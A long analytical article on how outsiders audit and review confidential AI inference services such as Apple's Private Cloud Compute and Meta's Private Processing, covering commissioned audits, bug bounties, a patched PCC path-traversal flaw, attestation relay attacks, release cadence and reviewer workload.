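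Auditors also get help from the people who wrote the code. An engineer could explain in a few minutes what an outside researcher might spend weeks working out from a binary. Meta and Google both answered auditors' questions in dedicated chat groups.

Paid auditors also have time for dull work that few academics would build a career on, such as checking whether a server starts an unnecessary network connection. NCC Group's team checked this at Meta and found that the host could attach a network card to the protected machine, which would start the card automatically. An attacker could have used the card to send out private data. Meta blocked this, and NCC Group confirmed the fix.

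Commissioned auditors can also find flaws before a service has users. Meta's auditors reported their findings before launch, so the flaws Meta had fully repaired by then never put users at risk. Researchers who must wait for a published binary often start after people have begun sending real messages.

### Scope and payment

An operator can also exclude awkward questions from an audit. Neither of Meta's auditors reviewed AMD's or NVIDIA's firmware, or the outside services that Fastly and Cloudflare run. Meta can't hand over other companies' code, but its privacy promise still depends on those parts. Trail of Bits also didn't review the filter for server logs. NCC Group did review log filtering and reported two problems, which Meta fixed, so hiring a second firm partly made up for that omission.

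Auditors who hope for another contract have a reason to be tactful, which may influence what they write. NCC Group's list of public reports includes work for Meta in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and for Google in 2024 and 2025. The firm also reviewed Confidential Space, Google's protected environment for customers' own programs, in 2022 and 2025.

In their published reports, the consultants seem willing to criticize their clients. Trail of Bits gave Meta eight high-severity findings, including one for images that outsiders couldn't rebuild. NCC Group told Google's users that Google could expose their data if it chose to. Both firms also have reputations to protect, and missing or playing down a serious flaw would embarrass them.

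The public sees only what operators agree to release. Trail of Bits notes that its report became public at Meta's request. In an earlier review of encrypted storage for Google, NCC Group (2024) worked from design documents without seeing source code. It left out some details at Google's request, to protect Google's intellectual property. A company that received a damaging report could keep it private, so the published audits may be more favourable than average. Nobody outside the companies knows how many audits are unpublished.

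An operator could reduce this problem by announcing each audit before it starts and giving the auditing firm the right to publish whatever it finds. Someone other than the operator could also choose the firm or pay for the work. Of the examples here, the TDX reviews come closest to this, because the reviewers worked for customers who would suffer if the product failed.

### Tying a review to the software in use

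Even a thorough and honest audit covers only the software the auditors saw. Amazon's audit of Nitro is an older example of this problem, because customers can't verify that the machines in production run the audited software.

Trail of Bits' main review of Private Processing, in February 2025, covered a model server built on PyTorch, a widely used AI library. Because of one of the findings, Meta replaced that server with vLLM, the program whose logs could leak user data in some versions. Trail of Bits hadn't examined vLLM in the main review. It confirmed that the replacement solved the original problem, but it had only five days to check the fixes for all 28 findings.

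Google's service has gained persistent memory since the 2025 audit, so the audit doesn't show whether the service protects what it now stores.

The signed review certificates that Kocaoğullar and her co-authors proposed would solve part of this problem. After an audit, the firm would sign a statement listing the measurement of the software image, the parts it had reviewed and any remaining flaws. A phone could compare this measurement with the one in a server's attestation. If the software had changed since the audit, the two would differ, and the phone could warn the user or wait for a new review.

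Auditors who read source code would need reproducible builds to sign such a statement properly. Meta has made its images less dependent on internal systems and now records where their parts come from, but outsiders still couldn't rebuild the images when Trail of Bits checked the fixes. Without reproducible builds, an audit firm could supervise the build or examine the finished image, which would take more work.

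No operator discussed here appears to publish signed reviews of this kind. Existing audits identify software in ways that are less useful to a phone. NCC Group named the exact version of the open-source encryption library it reviewed for Google, but the library is only one part of the service. Trail of Bits identified Meta's internal code changes by number, but outsiders can't look those numbers up. Apple's provisioning checks use measurements, but EY's opinion covers a year of procedures and doesn't certify any particular release.

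Attestations for Intel's TDX module include a security version number that rises when Intel fixes important flaws. A customer can read Google's 2025 review, find out which versions fix the flaws it describes, and refuse to use a machine that reports an older version. This protects the customer from those flaws, but Google's researchers haven't signed a statement that the newer version is safe.

Trail of Bits suggested a more limited arrangement to Meta, with a fixed maximum delay between logging a new server image and releasing it to the public. If Meta had to hold an image back longer, perhaps because it contained an urgent security fix, an outside reviewer under contract would examine the changes and publicly attest to the result. Users would then have an independent opinion of the new software before its public release.

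## Flaws found by outside researchers and bounty hunters

Outside researchers choose their own targets, and the bounty hunters among them, unlike commissioned auditors, are paid only if an operator accepts their report of a flaw. Apple has offered bounties for PCC since October 2024 and has paid at least one, for a flaw in the program that sets up each server. Other researchers have found faults in live services, in chips, and in the protocol that connects a user's device to an attested server.

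### What Apple pays for a flaw in PCC

Apple bases the size of a reward on what the attack achieves and where the attacker has to start.

| Attacker's position | What the researcher demonstrates | Maximum reward |
|---|---|---|
| Remote | Running any code, with any permissions | $1,000,000 |
| Remote | Getting a user's request data, or sensitive information about requests, out of the protected system | $250,000 |
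| Privileged network position | Getting request data or other sensitive information about a user out of the protected system | $150,000 |
| Privileged network position | Running code that attestation doesn't cover | $100,000 |
| Not specified | Unexpected disclosure of data through a mistake in deployment or configuration | $50,000 |

A privileged network position is one from which someone can intercept or change a server's traffic, such as the data centre's own network. Apple also considers flaws outside these categories if they significantly affect PCC.

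When Apple overhauled its bounty programme in October 2025, it raised the top reward for an iPhone attack from $1 million to $2 million and increased several others, but its announcement didn't mention PCC. Apple still lists the same five PCC rewards as in 2024. The top PCC reward used to equal the basic top reward for an iPhone attack and is now half of it, so a researcher who could work on either has less reason to choose PCC.

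Some of the general terms also suit PCC poorly. Apple pays a 50% bonus for flaws unique to beta software, because it can fix them before most users are exposed. According to Apple's guidelines, PCC's server software has no beta releases, so bounty hunters can't earn this bonus for flaws in it. A flaw must affect the latest public software to earn the full reward, so bounty hunters have little reason to search retired releases, although a flaw in one could show that past users' data had leaked.

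The 2025 overhaul also introduced Target Flags, values built into Apple's operating systems that a researcher can capture to prove how far an attack got. Apple pays for reports that include a captured flag before it has a fix. PCC's operating system isn't among the six that Apple lists as supporting the flags, so PCC researchers probably aren't paid until Apple resolves the flaw. They lose the reward if they publish before then. Apple says it resolves most reports within 90 days.

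Neither Meta nor Google seems to publish a comparable list of rewards for its attested service. Google said in 2025 that it planned to pay people who find flaws in Private AI Compute. Both companies run general bounty programmes that may cover these services, but researchers can't easily tell what a flaw would earn. For Google's service, access may matter more than money, since the public can't download the binaries.

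### The flaw in PCC's startup program

Drinor Selmanaj, the founder and chief technology officer of the security firm Sentry, earned $150,000 for a flaw in PCC, according to *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (Amir, 2026). The flaw's official number is CVE-2026-20685.

The flaw was in darwin-init, the first ordinary program to run when a PCC server starts. The program has root privileges, which let it write almost anywhere on the server's data disk. It fetches a configuration that lists the packages to install, then downloads, unpacks and installs them, and restarts everything above the kernel.

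Each file in an archive has a name, and darwin-init added that name to the path of the folder where it was unpacking the archive. It didn't check whether the name contained "../", which means "go up one folder". As Sentry explains, the unpacking folder had this form:

/var/tmp/darwin-init/cryptex/[identifier]/

A file named "../../../../db/example" would go up four folders and end up in /var/db/. Programmers call this well-known kind of mistake a path traversal.

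The mistake affected only some archives. To choose an unpacking routine, darwin-init read the first four bytes of a file. Apple's own archive formats have a marker there, but tar, an older and very common format, has its marker 257 bytes in. Tar files therefore went to a general routine, which contained the flaw. That routine used a common library called libarchive, and darwin-init had left the library's optional security settings off.

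Two other checks could have stopped the attack. One was a function named `validate(cryptexConfig:)`, which darwin-init called before installing a package, but the function was empty in the published source. The other was an optional hash in the configuration. It would have exposed an altered package, but an attacker who supplied the configuration could leave it out.

Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes* describes how Selmanaj turned the flaw into a leak. The full attack works like this:

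1. The attacker gives the server a configuration that points to a malicious archive and omits the hash.
2. darwin-init unpacks the archive and writes one of its files to a part of the disk that survives the restart.
3. The archive also contains a valid package. Without one, the installation would fail and the server would never finish starting.
4. After the restart, the logging program splunkloggingd finds the planted file, treats it as its own configuration, and sends logs to the attacker's server.

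In this attack, the program that is supposed to filter PCC's logs sent them to the wrong place.

The logs showed which app had made a request, what type of task it was, how long the server took to respond, and how many tokens (pieces of text) the prompt and answer contained, which is a rough measure of their length. The reported fields didn't include the text of prompts or answers, but comments in Apple's source code reportedly mark some of those fields as unsuitable for public logging.

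Attestation would not have revealed the planted file to the user, because it covered the approved software and packages but not the files on the server's writable disk. The unmeasured settings file in WhatsApp's service had left a similar gap.

### What the demonstration established

Selmanaj ran the attack only in the VRE, which starts up differently from a real server. But real servers very probably had the flaw too. Its public record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), uses information from Apple and lists PCC's server software as affected.

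Nobody has publicly shown the whole attack working on a production server. According to the record, an attacker would need a privileged network position, and Selmanaj's method depended on supplying the configuration. A stranger on the internet could not have carried out the attack just by sending PCC a request. A dishonest employee or an intruder in the data centre might have managed it, unless other controls stopped them. PCC is designed to keep data private from such people too, so the flaw was a breach of its design. When the record appeared in May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no attacks that used the flaw.

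CISA also gave the flaw a severity score of 6.5 out of 10, rating its impact as high on confidentiality and none on integrity. The integrity rating is odd because the flaw let an attacker write files as root. Apple's reward was the maximum for getting sensitive information out of PCC from a privileged network position.

Apple fixed the flaw in PCC release 5E290.3 by improving how darwin-init checks paths. The record lists no change to what attestation covers. If files on the writable disk are still outside the measurement, another flaw that lets someone plant a file could have the same effect.

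### How long the faulty code was public

Apple released PCC's binaries, its first source code and the VRE on 24 October 2024. MITRE's record of the flaw appeared almost 19 months later, on 18 May 2026, and lists every release before 5E290.3 as affected. If that is true of the early releases, anyone with a suitable Mac could have found the flaw for most of those 19 months. The record may be wrong about them, since companies sometimes list all earlier versions without testing each one.

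Selmanaj must have reported the flaw before Apple disclosed it, but the date isn't public. MITRE reserved the CVE number on 11 November 2025, though companies often reserve numbers in batches before they need them. If Apple took the 90 days it considers typical, the flaw would have been open to inspection for about 16 months before anyone reported it.

It is less clear how long the source code had been public. 9to5Mac's *Security Bite* listed nine projects in the first release, not including darwin-init. But the list was incomplete, because it also left out splunkloggingd, which Apple had named as part of that release. darwin-init could also have been inside another project, such as darwinOSBits. Apple's repository had changed by April 2025, and Apple may have added darwin-init then or later.

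The public source could therefore have contained the flaw for up to 19 months, or for much less. How long it was there matters for judging reviewers, because the empty validation function would have been easy to notice in the source and much harder to notice in a binary without symbols. A reviewer who noticed it would have had good reason to look for other missing checks.

### Relay attacks on attested connections

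Reviewers can also find faults in a design that programmers implemented correctly. In July 2026, SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* described work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar, a researcher at TU Dresden, on a protocol called attested TLS.

Ordinary TLS encrypts the connection between a browser and a website and checks the website's identity. Attested TLS adds an attestation, so the user's device can also check the server's software. Suppose an attacker redirects a phone from an attested server to a machine the attacker controls. This machine requests an attestation from a genuine server and passes it on. The phone finds the attestation valid and encrypts the user's message for the attacker's machine.

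Designers try to prevent this by tying the attestation to the connection, for example by having the genuine server sign a value unique to that connection. Sardar's team tested seven such methods, and none stopped the relay. The underlying problem is that attestation shows what software a server is running but not whether it is the machine the user meant to reach. Two servers running identical software can look equally acceptable to the phone, even if an attacker has compromised one of them.

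According to SC Media, the problem affects Meta's Private Processing and Edgeless Systems' Contrast, which runs programs in protected hardware. A related vulnerability, CVE-2026-33697, has a high severity rating. SC Media doesn't report any attacks on real users. It also doesn't mention PCC, but that doesn't prove PCC is safe from similar attacks.

After its audit, Meta added a random value that stops an attacker from reusing an old attestation, which was the problem the auditors had described. The finding shows that this repair didn't solve the wider problem, because a relayed attestation is new.

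Someone reading Meta's code line by line might miss the wider problem, because the code could follow the protocol exactly. To find it, a reviewer has to consider what an attacker could do with several machines and messages at once. The IETF group writing a standard for attested connections is therefore including formal verification in its work. A fault of this kind affects every product that uses the protocol in the same way, so one finding can help several operators.

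### Other public findings

The table includes the other outside findings discussed so far because the bounty case alone would give too narrow a picture. These findings range from exploitable flaws to departures from what an operator had published.

| Finder | What they found | Where they tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Selmanaj | PCC's startup program could write files outside the intended folder | PCC software in the VRE |
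| Sardar and colleagues | An attacker can relay a genuine server's attestation | Seven ways of tying attestations to TLS connections |
| Dittmar and colleagues | PCC accepted tokens with overwritten signatures, although the published source checks them | Apple's live service |
| Bednar | A gateway built its code at startup, so its measurement might not identify the code in use | Venice's live service |
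| Gu and colleagues | NVIDIA's encrypted command channel leaves some information readable | One H100 GPU |
| Shen and Qin | Software can extract the secret behind attestations on AMD's Milan processors | An AMD processor, with no AI service |

Only Selmanaj is known to have received a bounty for one of these findings. The others came from academic work or from someone checking a service he used. Several also involve components that Apple's PCC rewards wouldn't cover, such as AMD's processors. Counting bounties would therefore miss most of what outsiders have found.

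### Reading a short list of findings

The list is short compared with the number of flaws found in Apple's other software. In September 2026 alone, Apple patched 273 vulnerabilities across its operating systems, according to Zero Day Initiative's *The Apple Security Update Review for September 2026* (2026). PCC's software may be much safer, since it lacks many of a Mac's features and so gives attackers fewer ways in. PCC also shares code with Apple's other systems, and Apple may count flaws in the shared parts under macOS or iOS. Far more people study Macs and iPhones, too, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference is due to better code.

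Suppose that any competent researcher who studies a service has a 2% chance of finding each flaw in it. If the service has one flaw and 200 researchers study it, the chance that somebody finds the flaw is

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98

so the public will very probably hear of one flaw, and none will be left. If the service has 50 flaws and only one researcher studies it, the expected number of findings is 50 × 0.02 = 1. The public again hears of one flaw, but 49 remain. The numbers are invented, and real flaws vary in difficulty, but the same public record is compatible with very different levels of safety.

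Apple doesn't treat a lack of reports as proof that code is sound. Since 2020 it has offered rewards for getting past Gatekeeper, which blocks malicious apps on Macs. By October 2025 nobody had reported a complete bypass that needed no user action, and Apple raised the reward to $100,000 to encourage deeper research.

To interpret PCC's record, outsiders would need to know how many people have looked for flaws and how hard they tried. Apple says it has paid more than $35 million to over 800 researchers since 2020, but it doesn't say how many of them worked on PCC. By April 2025, 804 people had bookmarked PCC's source code on GitHub and 37 were following changes to it, which shows interest in the code but not how many people reviewed it. Even published descriptions of the code can be superficial. 9to5Mac's list of projects described CloudBoard, which handles requests on the server, as a tool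 for sharing a clipboard between devices.

Apple could help by publishing these figures for PCC:

- **Participants.** The number of people who started a release in the VRE would show whether one researcher or several hundred had tried. It would be more useful than the number of downloads, since many people download tools and never use them.
- **Hours.** Apple could ask researchers to estimate the time they spent on each component, including those who found nothing. Somebody who spends three months on the log filter without finding a flaw provides evidence that it works, but has little to publish and no reward to claim.
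- **Rejected reports.** Apple would need to give its reasons for rejecting them. A hundred careful attacks that failed would be reassuring, while a hundred invented flaws would reveal almost nothing about the software.
- **Duplicates.** If researchers keep reporting flaws that Apple already knows about, there are probably fewer left to find.

The last figure can even support a rough calculation. A rule developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates the chance that the next valid report will describe a new flaw as

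f₁ / n

where n is the number of valid reports so far and f₁ is the number of flaws that only one person has reported. Suppose Apple had received 20 valid reports about PCC. If 18 flaws had one report each and another had two, the chance that the next report would be new would be 18/20, or 90%. If only one flaw had a single report and the other 19 reports described a few familiar flaws, it would be 1/20, or 5%. The rule works best when researchers search independently. If many of them use the same AI tool, they may all find the same flaws and make the software look better explored than it is.

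Outsiders can't check how Apple decides which reports are duplicates, and some researchers distrust its decisions. *No Bounty for Mysk* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the security researchers Mysk, who reported a macOS flaw in October 2025. Apple fixed it in March 2026, then told them that their report was a duplicate and paid them nothing. Mysk found it hard to believe that two independent reports had arrived so close together when the flaw had been in all earlier versions of macOS. Apple may have been right, since researchers sometimes find the same flaw at about the same time. Mysk said they would no longer report Apple flaws through the bounty programme. If other researchers do the same, the number of reports will fall for reasons unrelated to the safety of the code.

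### AI-written reports

AI has made it much easier to find real flaws and to write convincing reports of flaws that don't exist, and the same reviewers receive both. Waichulis (2026), in *Security Bite*, noticed that Apple credited many of the fixes in its July 2026 updates to Claude, Codex and other AI tools and labs. The Italian start-up Bynario used ChatGPT to identify more than 50 bugs in macOS in three weeks, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple limits bug bounty programs as it struggles to keep pace* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*. They included a chain of flaws that could give an attacker full control of a Mac. Apple was still reviewing Bynario's reports when the article appeared.

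In June 2026, Apple began limiting how many new bug reports a researcher can have open at once (Washenko, August 2026, *Apple caps bug bounty program due to deluge of AI submissions*). Researchers can ask for a higher limit. There is also a 30-day waiting period. Apple uses AI to help sort the reports, but a person still has to confirm each flaw.

Checking reports can become a bottleneck. Suppose a team can check 100 reports a week. It used to receive 80 and confirmed the 40 that were real. Now it receives 1,000, of which 100 are real. If the team can't tell in advance which are real and picks reports at random, it will confirm about 10. That is a quarter as many as before, even though researchers have found more than twice as many flaws. Better sorting would help, as would requiring a working demonstration with every report.

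Apple's guidelines now contain such a rule. They require reliable steps to reproduce a flaw, ask researchers to avoid long AI-written descriptions, and exclude flaws that AI found but nobody properly validated. Apple may stop processing a researcher's reports for 180 days if they repeatedly break the rules, and may permanently remove them after more than two such pauses. A PCC researcher can use the VRE to give the required demonstration, as Selmanaj did, which should help a real flaw stand out.

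But the limits can delay good reports. In TechSpot's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports*, Bynario says the new policy held up its attempts to report dozens of vulnerabilities. A cap on each researcher restricts the most productive ones the most, and it doesn't stop a thousand people from filling the queue with one bad report each. During a 180-day pause, Apple still accepts reports that capture a Target Flag or include a complete virtual copy of iOS or macOS, but neither exception mentions PCC. Apple has also promised access to live PCC servers through the bounty programme, so a suspended researcher might lose that access too.

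These limits make the number of published flaws still harder to interpret. If Apple announces fewer PCC flaws next year, the software may have improved, or more reports may be waiting to be read. Publishing the number of unread reports and the typical waiting time would help outsiders tell which.

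## How often the software changes and how much can be reviewed

Apple's queue contains flaws that somebody has already found. Code that nobody has read is a separate backlog, and every release can add to it. How fast it grows depends on how often operators release software, how much they change each time and how quickly people can read the code. Public records give release dates for some services but very little information about the size of the changes.

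### Counting releases

PCC's transparency log should give the most reliable count of releases, because phones reject software that isn't in it. Anyone with a suitable Mac can list the releases with Apple's tools, but Apple gave no total when it announced the tools, and nobody else seems to have published one. MITRE's record of the startup flaw lists a single release, 5E290.3, which doesn't look like a sequential number, and refers readers to Apple's release notes.

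Apple created the GitHub repository for the published source code on 24 October 2024. Its latest recorded update was on 11 April 2025, less than an hour before the software index ecosyste.ms checked it. The index doesn't show how many updates Apple made or how many lines changed, and it doesn't cover anything Apple added after the check.

Changes are easier to count on some other operators' pages. NEAR AI runs open-weight models in protected virtual machines, and its *Releases* page lists versions of their configuration files. Tinfoil records the models it adds and removes in its *Changelog*. Edgeless Systems' *Privatemode AI* is a public repository with the source code of every trusted component of Privatemode. For comparison, Google Cloud's *Confidential Space release notes* and the matching news feed, *Confidential Space*, give the dates of new system images for a protected environment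 in which customers run their own programs.

| Service | What the count includes | Count | What the record leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEAR AI | Releases of configuration files, 26 February to 4 March | 10 | Whether each one reached the servers |
| Tinfoil | "New Model" entries, January to November 2026 | 14 | Releases of the server image |
| Privatemode | Commits (recorded changes) in the public repository | 30 | Dates and sizes |
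| Confidential Space | System images, 20 May to 10 August 2026 | 3 | Customers' own programs |

These counts measure different things and can't be used to rank the services by speed, but they show how quickly model-serving software can change. NEAR AI published five of its ten releases on 1 March, all within three and a half hours and two of them four minutes apart. Its list skips version numbers 35 and 36 and gives no year, though the models it names suggest 2026. The gaps between Google Cloud's images were five weeks and almost seven weeks.

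Services also add and remove models quickly. By November, Tinfoil had removed eight of its 14 new models, or set a date for removing them, within about four months of adding each one. A new model can also require new code. NEAR AI had to install the latest version of Transformers, a widely used library for running models, because its existing software didn't support the design of a model called GLM-5.

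Privatemode's 30 commits are the hardest to interpret, since a commit can be anything from a corrected spelling to an entire release. The build instructions use v1.30.0 as an example version number. That would fit one commit per release, but the match may be a coincidence. If Edgeless Systems combines each release into one commit, reviewers can see everything that changed but not the separate steps or the reasons for them.

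### The delay before outsiders get the code

Nobody seems to have measured how long PCC releases serve users before their images become available. Apple's 90 days is a maximum, and the usual delay could be much shorter. An outsider could measure it by checking the log every day, noting each new release and trying to download its image until the download worked. The count would start at the log entry, because outsiders can't easily see when a release handles its first request.

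The dates for PCC on Google Cloud are only rough. Counting from early July, the binaries are already about five months late, unless Apple has quietly released them. Apple planned to add the preview's protections gradually, so the first release that reviewers receive may differ a lot from the one that handled July's requests.

Operators that use GitHub can publish with almost no delay. Tinfoil's command-line checker looks up the latest release there when it verifies a server, so the release must be public for the check to work. solstone's makers announced their new server image the week it entered service and linked to its release notes. NEAR AI gives the time of each release to the minute, but without deployment times nobody can tell whether the files appeared before or after the servers started using them.

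Delaying the release of code does the most damage when the software is short-lived. Tinfoil added GLM-5.3 Flash in September and withdrew it in October, less than six weeks later. If an operator withheld such a model's code for 90 days, reviewers would receive it after people had stopped using the model.

### The hours a full review would take

The calculation below is illustrative, because the release records above don't give the number of changed lines. It assumes that a reviewer reads 200 lines an hour and that an operator releases software every two weeks, with 20,000 changed lines each time. Reading the changes would take 20,000 / 200 = 100 hours. A full-time reviewer has about 80 working hours in two weeks, so the operator would need 1.25 reviewers. In general, the number needed is

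N = C / (v × H)

where C is the number of changed lines in a release, v is the reading speed in lines per hour, and H is the number of working hours between releases.

| Situation | Full-time reviewers needed |
|---|---|
| 20,000 lines every two weeks, at 200 lines an hour | 1.25 |
| The same amount every week | 2.5 |
| Every two weeks, but two people read each line | 2.5 |
| Every two weeks, at 50 lines an hour | 5 |
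| Every two weeks, but only 2,000 lines can affect privacy | 0.125 |

Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues describe weekly updates as common for cloud services, so the second row may be realistic for some operators.

Someone also has to read the existing code. A first reading of a two-million-line system takes 10,000 hours, or about five years for one person. In that time the operator would change 2.6 million lines, many of them more than once, so a lone reviewer would never catch up. Ten people could finish in six months, during which about 260,000 lines would change.

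One full-time reviewer could read 16,000 of the 20,000 changed lines in each release, leaving 4,000 unread. After a year of 26 releases, 104,000 changed lines would have gone into service without an outside reader. A volunteer with five hours a week could read 2,000 lines per release, or 10%.

Actual reviews suggest that these estimates are too optimistic. Intel added 34,862 lines to its TDX module in version 1.5. At 200 lines an hour, one person could read them in about 174 hours, or a little over four weeks. Google's team spent five months on that version, partly because it also tested the module on a real machine and built working attacks. NCC Group's review of WhatsApp's service took 115 person-days, or about 920 hours. If its consultants had spent all that time reading at the same rate, they could have covered 184,000 lines, less than a tenth of a two-million-line system.

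Apple's published source would take much less time to review. At 40 characters a line, the 1.49 megabytes recorded in April 2025 would be about 37,000 lines, or nearly five weeks of reading at 200 lines an hour. The true number of lines could be several times higher, because GitHub normally stores code in compressed form. The rest of PCC is available only as binaries without symbols, which reviewers would have to read far more slowly. AI reviewers could read much faster, but this helps only if they notice the flaws.

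At $300,000 a year for each reviewer, the first reading would cost $1.5 million, and reviewing the changes would cost another $375,000 a year. Apple, Google and Meta could easily afford this, but for a small operator it could be more than the service earns.

### What a review of the changes can miss

Reviewers can save time by reading only the changes, but the number of changed lines can be a poor measure of how much the software has changed. Most AI services depend on other people's code, and an operator can replace much of it by editing a few lines of configuration. On 1 March, NEAR AI switched the proxy services for its smaller models from a Python program to a Rust one. The next day it moved all its copies of vLLM, the model server, to a new version. A reviewer who read only the edited configuration would have seen none of the new code.

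NEAR AI's instructions for GLM-5 also said to install the latest Transformers code from source, so the version installed can change each time an operator builds the software. To know what ran on a particular day, a reviewer would need a record of the exact version installed.

It is unclear how much borrowed code anyone reads before an operator adopts it. NEAR AI's release notes don't mention a review of the new vLLM or Transformers code. Outsiders can tell from the hashes in solstone's build recipe exactly which version of each input went in, but not whether anybody read it.

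Code can become dangerous without changing. One example is the shared picture store that jer and extro found in solstone's model server. A store like this may be harmless on a computer with one user but become a privacy problem when an operator runs the same program in a shared cloud service. Someone comparing two versions of the model server wouldn't see any change to the store.

Flaws can also come from two components that each seem acceptable alone. The attack on PCC's startup program combined a faulty unpacking routine with a logging program that, according to Cyber Security News, started whenever a configuration file was in a certain place. A reviewer had to know both programs to see the leak. Someone who reviewed the logging program alone might have assumed that only Apple's software could put a file there, and someone who reviewed the unpacking routine alone might not have known that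 such a file would cause logs to be sent.

New features can also break assumptions that older code depends on. ConductAtlas's copy of the contents page for Apple's security guide lists 11 topics under PCC applications, including speech synthesis and the analysis of home security videos. One of them, the Multi-Turn Agent, keeps a limited amount of information from one request to the next. Older code may have relied on each request's data being deleted when the request ended. A reviewer of the agent would have to find any such code and check whether it still works safely, even if Apple hadn't edited it.

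Small settings can also matter. On 2 March, NEAR AI configured its newer proxy services to report usage to its cloud interface and to write structured logs. The release notes describe each change in one line, without showing the proxy's code. Usage reports normally contain billing figures, not conversations, but a reviewer would want to confirm this in the code.

### Patching before anyone has reviewed the patch

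Waiting for a review is safest when the software already in use has no known flaws. If it has known flaws, users remain exposed during the wait. In November 2026, solstone's makers faced this problem when they kept a server image with two known flaws running beside its fixed replacement.

The overlap follows from solstone's fixed list of accepted measurements. Older versions of the program didn't accept the new image, so switching off the old image immediately would have cut off their users until they updated.

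Updating didn't fully protect users either, because the new version could still connect to the old image as well as the replacement. The company could have made the new version reject the old image, as long as it had enough servers running the replacement. Users who updated would then have been safe from the two flaws, and the others would have kept a working but vulnerable service.

Publishing the fix may also have helped attackers, because the release notes described both flaws while some servers still had them. Keeping the notes private until no server ran the old image would have reduced this risk, but users and reviewers would have known less about the software handling users' data. The same risk is one argument for letting operators of closed services briefly delay publishing a patch.

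An outside review would have made the exposure longer, and the company released the fix without one. Suppose that a known flaw has a 0.5% chance of being exploited each day and that a review takes 14 days. The chance that somebody exploits it during the review is

1 − 0.995¹⁴ ≈ 0.068

or about 7%. Suppose also that the patch has a 1% chance of containing an equally harmful new flaw, and that a reviewer would notice it 30% of the time. The review would then prevent harm in only 0.3% of cases, so the operator should release the patch at once. With these invented numbers, waiting would make sense only if the patch had more than about a 23% chance of containing such a flaw.

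Users lose little by waiting two weeks for a release that only adds features, such as a new voice or a faster model, and its new code may bring new flaws. This suggests reviewing feature releases before they enter service and urgent patches afterwards. But a dishonest operator could call any release an urgent patch, so somebody still has to review the patches soon after they enter service.

How quickly a client accepts new software also matters. Tinfoil's checker looks up the latest release, so users can move to a patched version without installing a new program, but a harmful release could reach them just as quickly. solstone uses a fixed list, which slows down both patches and harmful releases.

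### Making review keep up

Operators can reduce the amount of code that has to be trusted. Tinfoil runs its billing and account management software outside its attested servers. That software is closed source, but it receives only usage data, not prompts or answers. PCC on Google Cloud reads incoming network data in a separate process, and Apple's guide describes an isolated program that decodes images and video. If the separation works, a flaw in one of these programs should do less damage, and reviewers can spend more of their time on other code.

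Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues note that minimal protected environments often require engineers to restructure existing programs, which takes considerable work. Protecting a whole virtual machine is easier but often means trusting a large, changing body of code. Reducing the amount of trusted code also helps least with the model server, which has to read the prompts. NEAR AI's releases show that the server's configuration can change several times in a morning.

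Less frequent releases give reviewers more time, but not necessarily less to read. An operator that switches from 20,000 lines every two weeks to 40,000 lines every four still needs 1.25 reviewers. Releasing less often saves work only when later changes replace earlier ones. Four of NEAR AI's five releases on 1 March dealt with installing the same library for GLM-5, and the last of them switched to a different installation tool. Someone reviewing one weekly release could have checked the final method and ignored the earlier attempts. But users wait longer for new models, and a company that competes by offering them early may find that hard to accept.

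Permanent, paid reviewers would address the shortage more directly. A person who works on the same service for years learns the unchanged code and is more likely to notice when a new feature conflicts with it. Familiarity can also create blind spots, so replacing part of the team from time to time would help.

Small operators that use the same software could share the cost of reviewing it. NEAR AI and Meta both use vLLM, as did the OpenPcc prototype. One team could review each new version for all of them and publish its findings. Each operator would still have to pay for a review of its own settings, since a safe version of vLLM can be run with unsafe settings.

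Under Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues' design, security experts can register signed reviews in the transparency log, and the user's software could refuse to send data unless the server's release has one. The log could also reject unreviewed releases, or the company that supplies the AI model could withhold the key that decrypts it until the company has seen a review. This last option may be the most practical for a small service, because a model company has its own reasons to be careful and can employ people who understand the evidence.

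Such a rule needs an exception for urgent patches. Kocaoğullar and her co-authors proposed promising a later audit, which a client could enforce by accepting an unreviewed patch for, say, 14 days and refusing it afterwards if no review had appeared. An operator could get around this by issuing another "urgent" patch every 13 days, so the client should also limit how many unreviewed releases it accepts in a row. Users would lose the service if reviewers fell behind, so the operator would have a strong reason to pay for enough reviewers. It would also have a reason to choose reviewers who sign quickly, so users or an independent body should decide whose signatures count.

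The client also needs a way to reject a release that a reviewer has already approved. A reviewer might have signed solstone's old image before anyone knew about its two flaws, and that signature would have remained valid. To protect users, the company would have to withdraw the old image from the list of accepted software once enough new servers were running, and each user's client would have to receive that update before sending its next request.

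## Experiments on human and AI code reviewers

The value of a reviewer's signature on a release depends on how likely the reviewer is to notice a flaw. Researchers have measured this likelihood by giving people code with known flaws. In one experiment it ranged from 3% to 68%, depending on the flaw and on whether people knew to look for security problems.

### People reviewing code with known flaws

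In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to manually review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three common types. None found all seven, and those with more experience weren't necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so a long list of findings may partly reflect a reviewer's readiness to suspect flaws.

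In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested whether instructions and checklists help reviewers find flaws. They asked 150 volunteers to review 160 lines of Java that registered new users of a website, to which they had added two flaws. If a database query failed, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected passwords with MD5, an outdated hash function.

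| Instructions | Participants | Found the logging flaw | Found the MD5 flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Look for security problems, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Look for security problems, with a 7-item checklist made for this code | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Across both flaws, the detection rate was 54% for people with security instructions and 12% for the others. The reported eightfold improvement is a ratio of odds, not of percentages. Neither checklist made a significant further difference.

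Years of programming experience didn't make a significant difference either. People who took longer found the logging flaw more often, as did those who said they think about vulnerabilities when writing their own code. Only one person in the ordinary group noticed the flaw, and that person worked at a bank that warns its staff about logging card numbers. Some of the others thought security was somebody else's job, and one expected a "separate security assessment".

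Someone who opens Apple's published source out of curiosity is probably most like the first group, whereas commissioned auditors know they are looking for security flaws.

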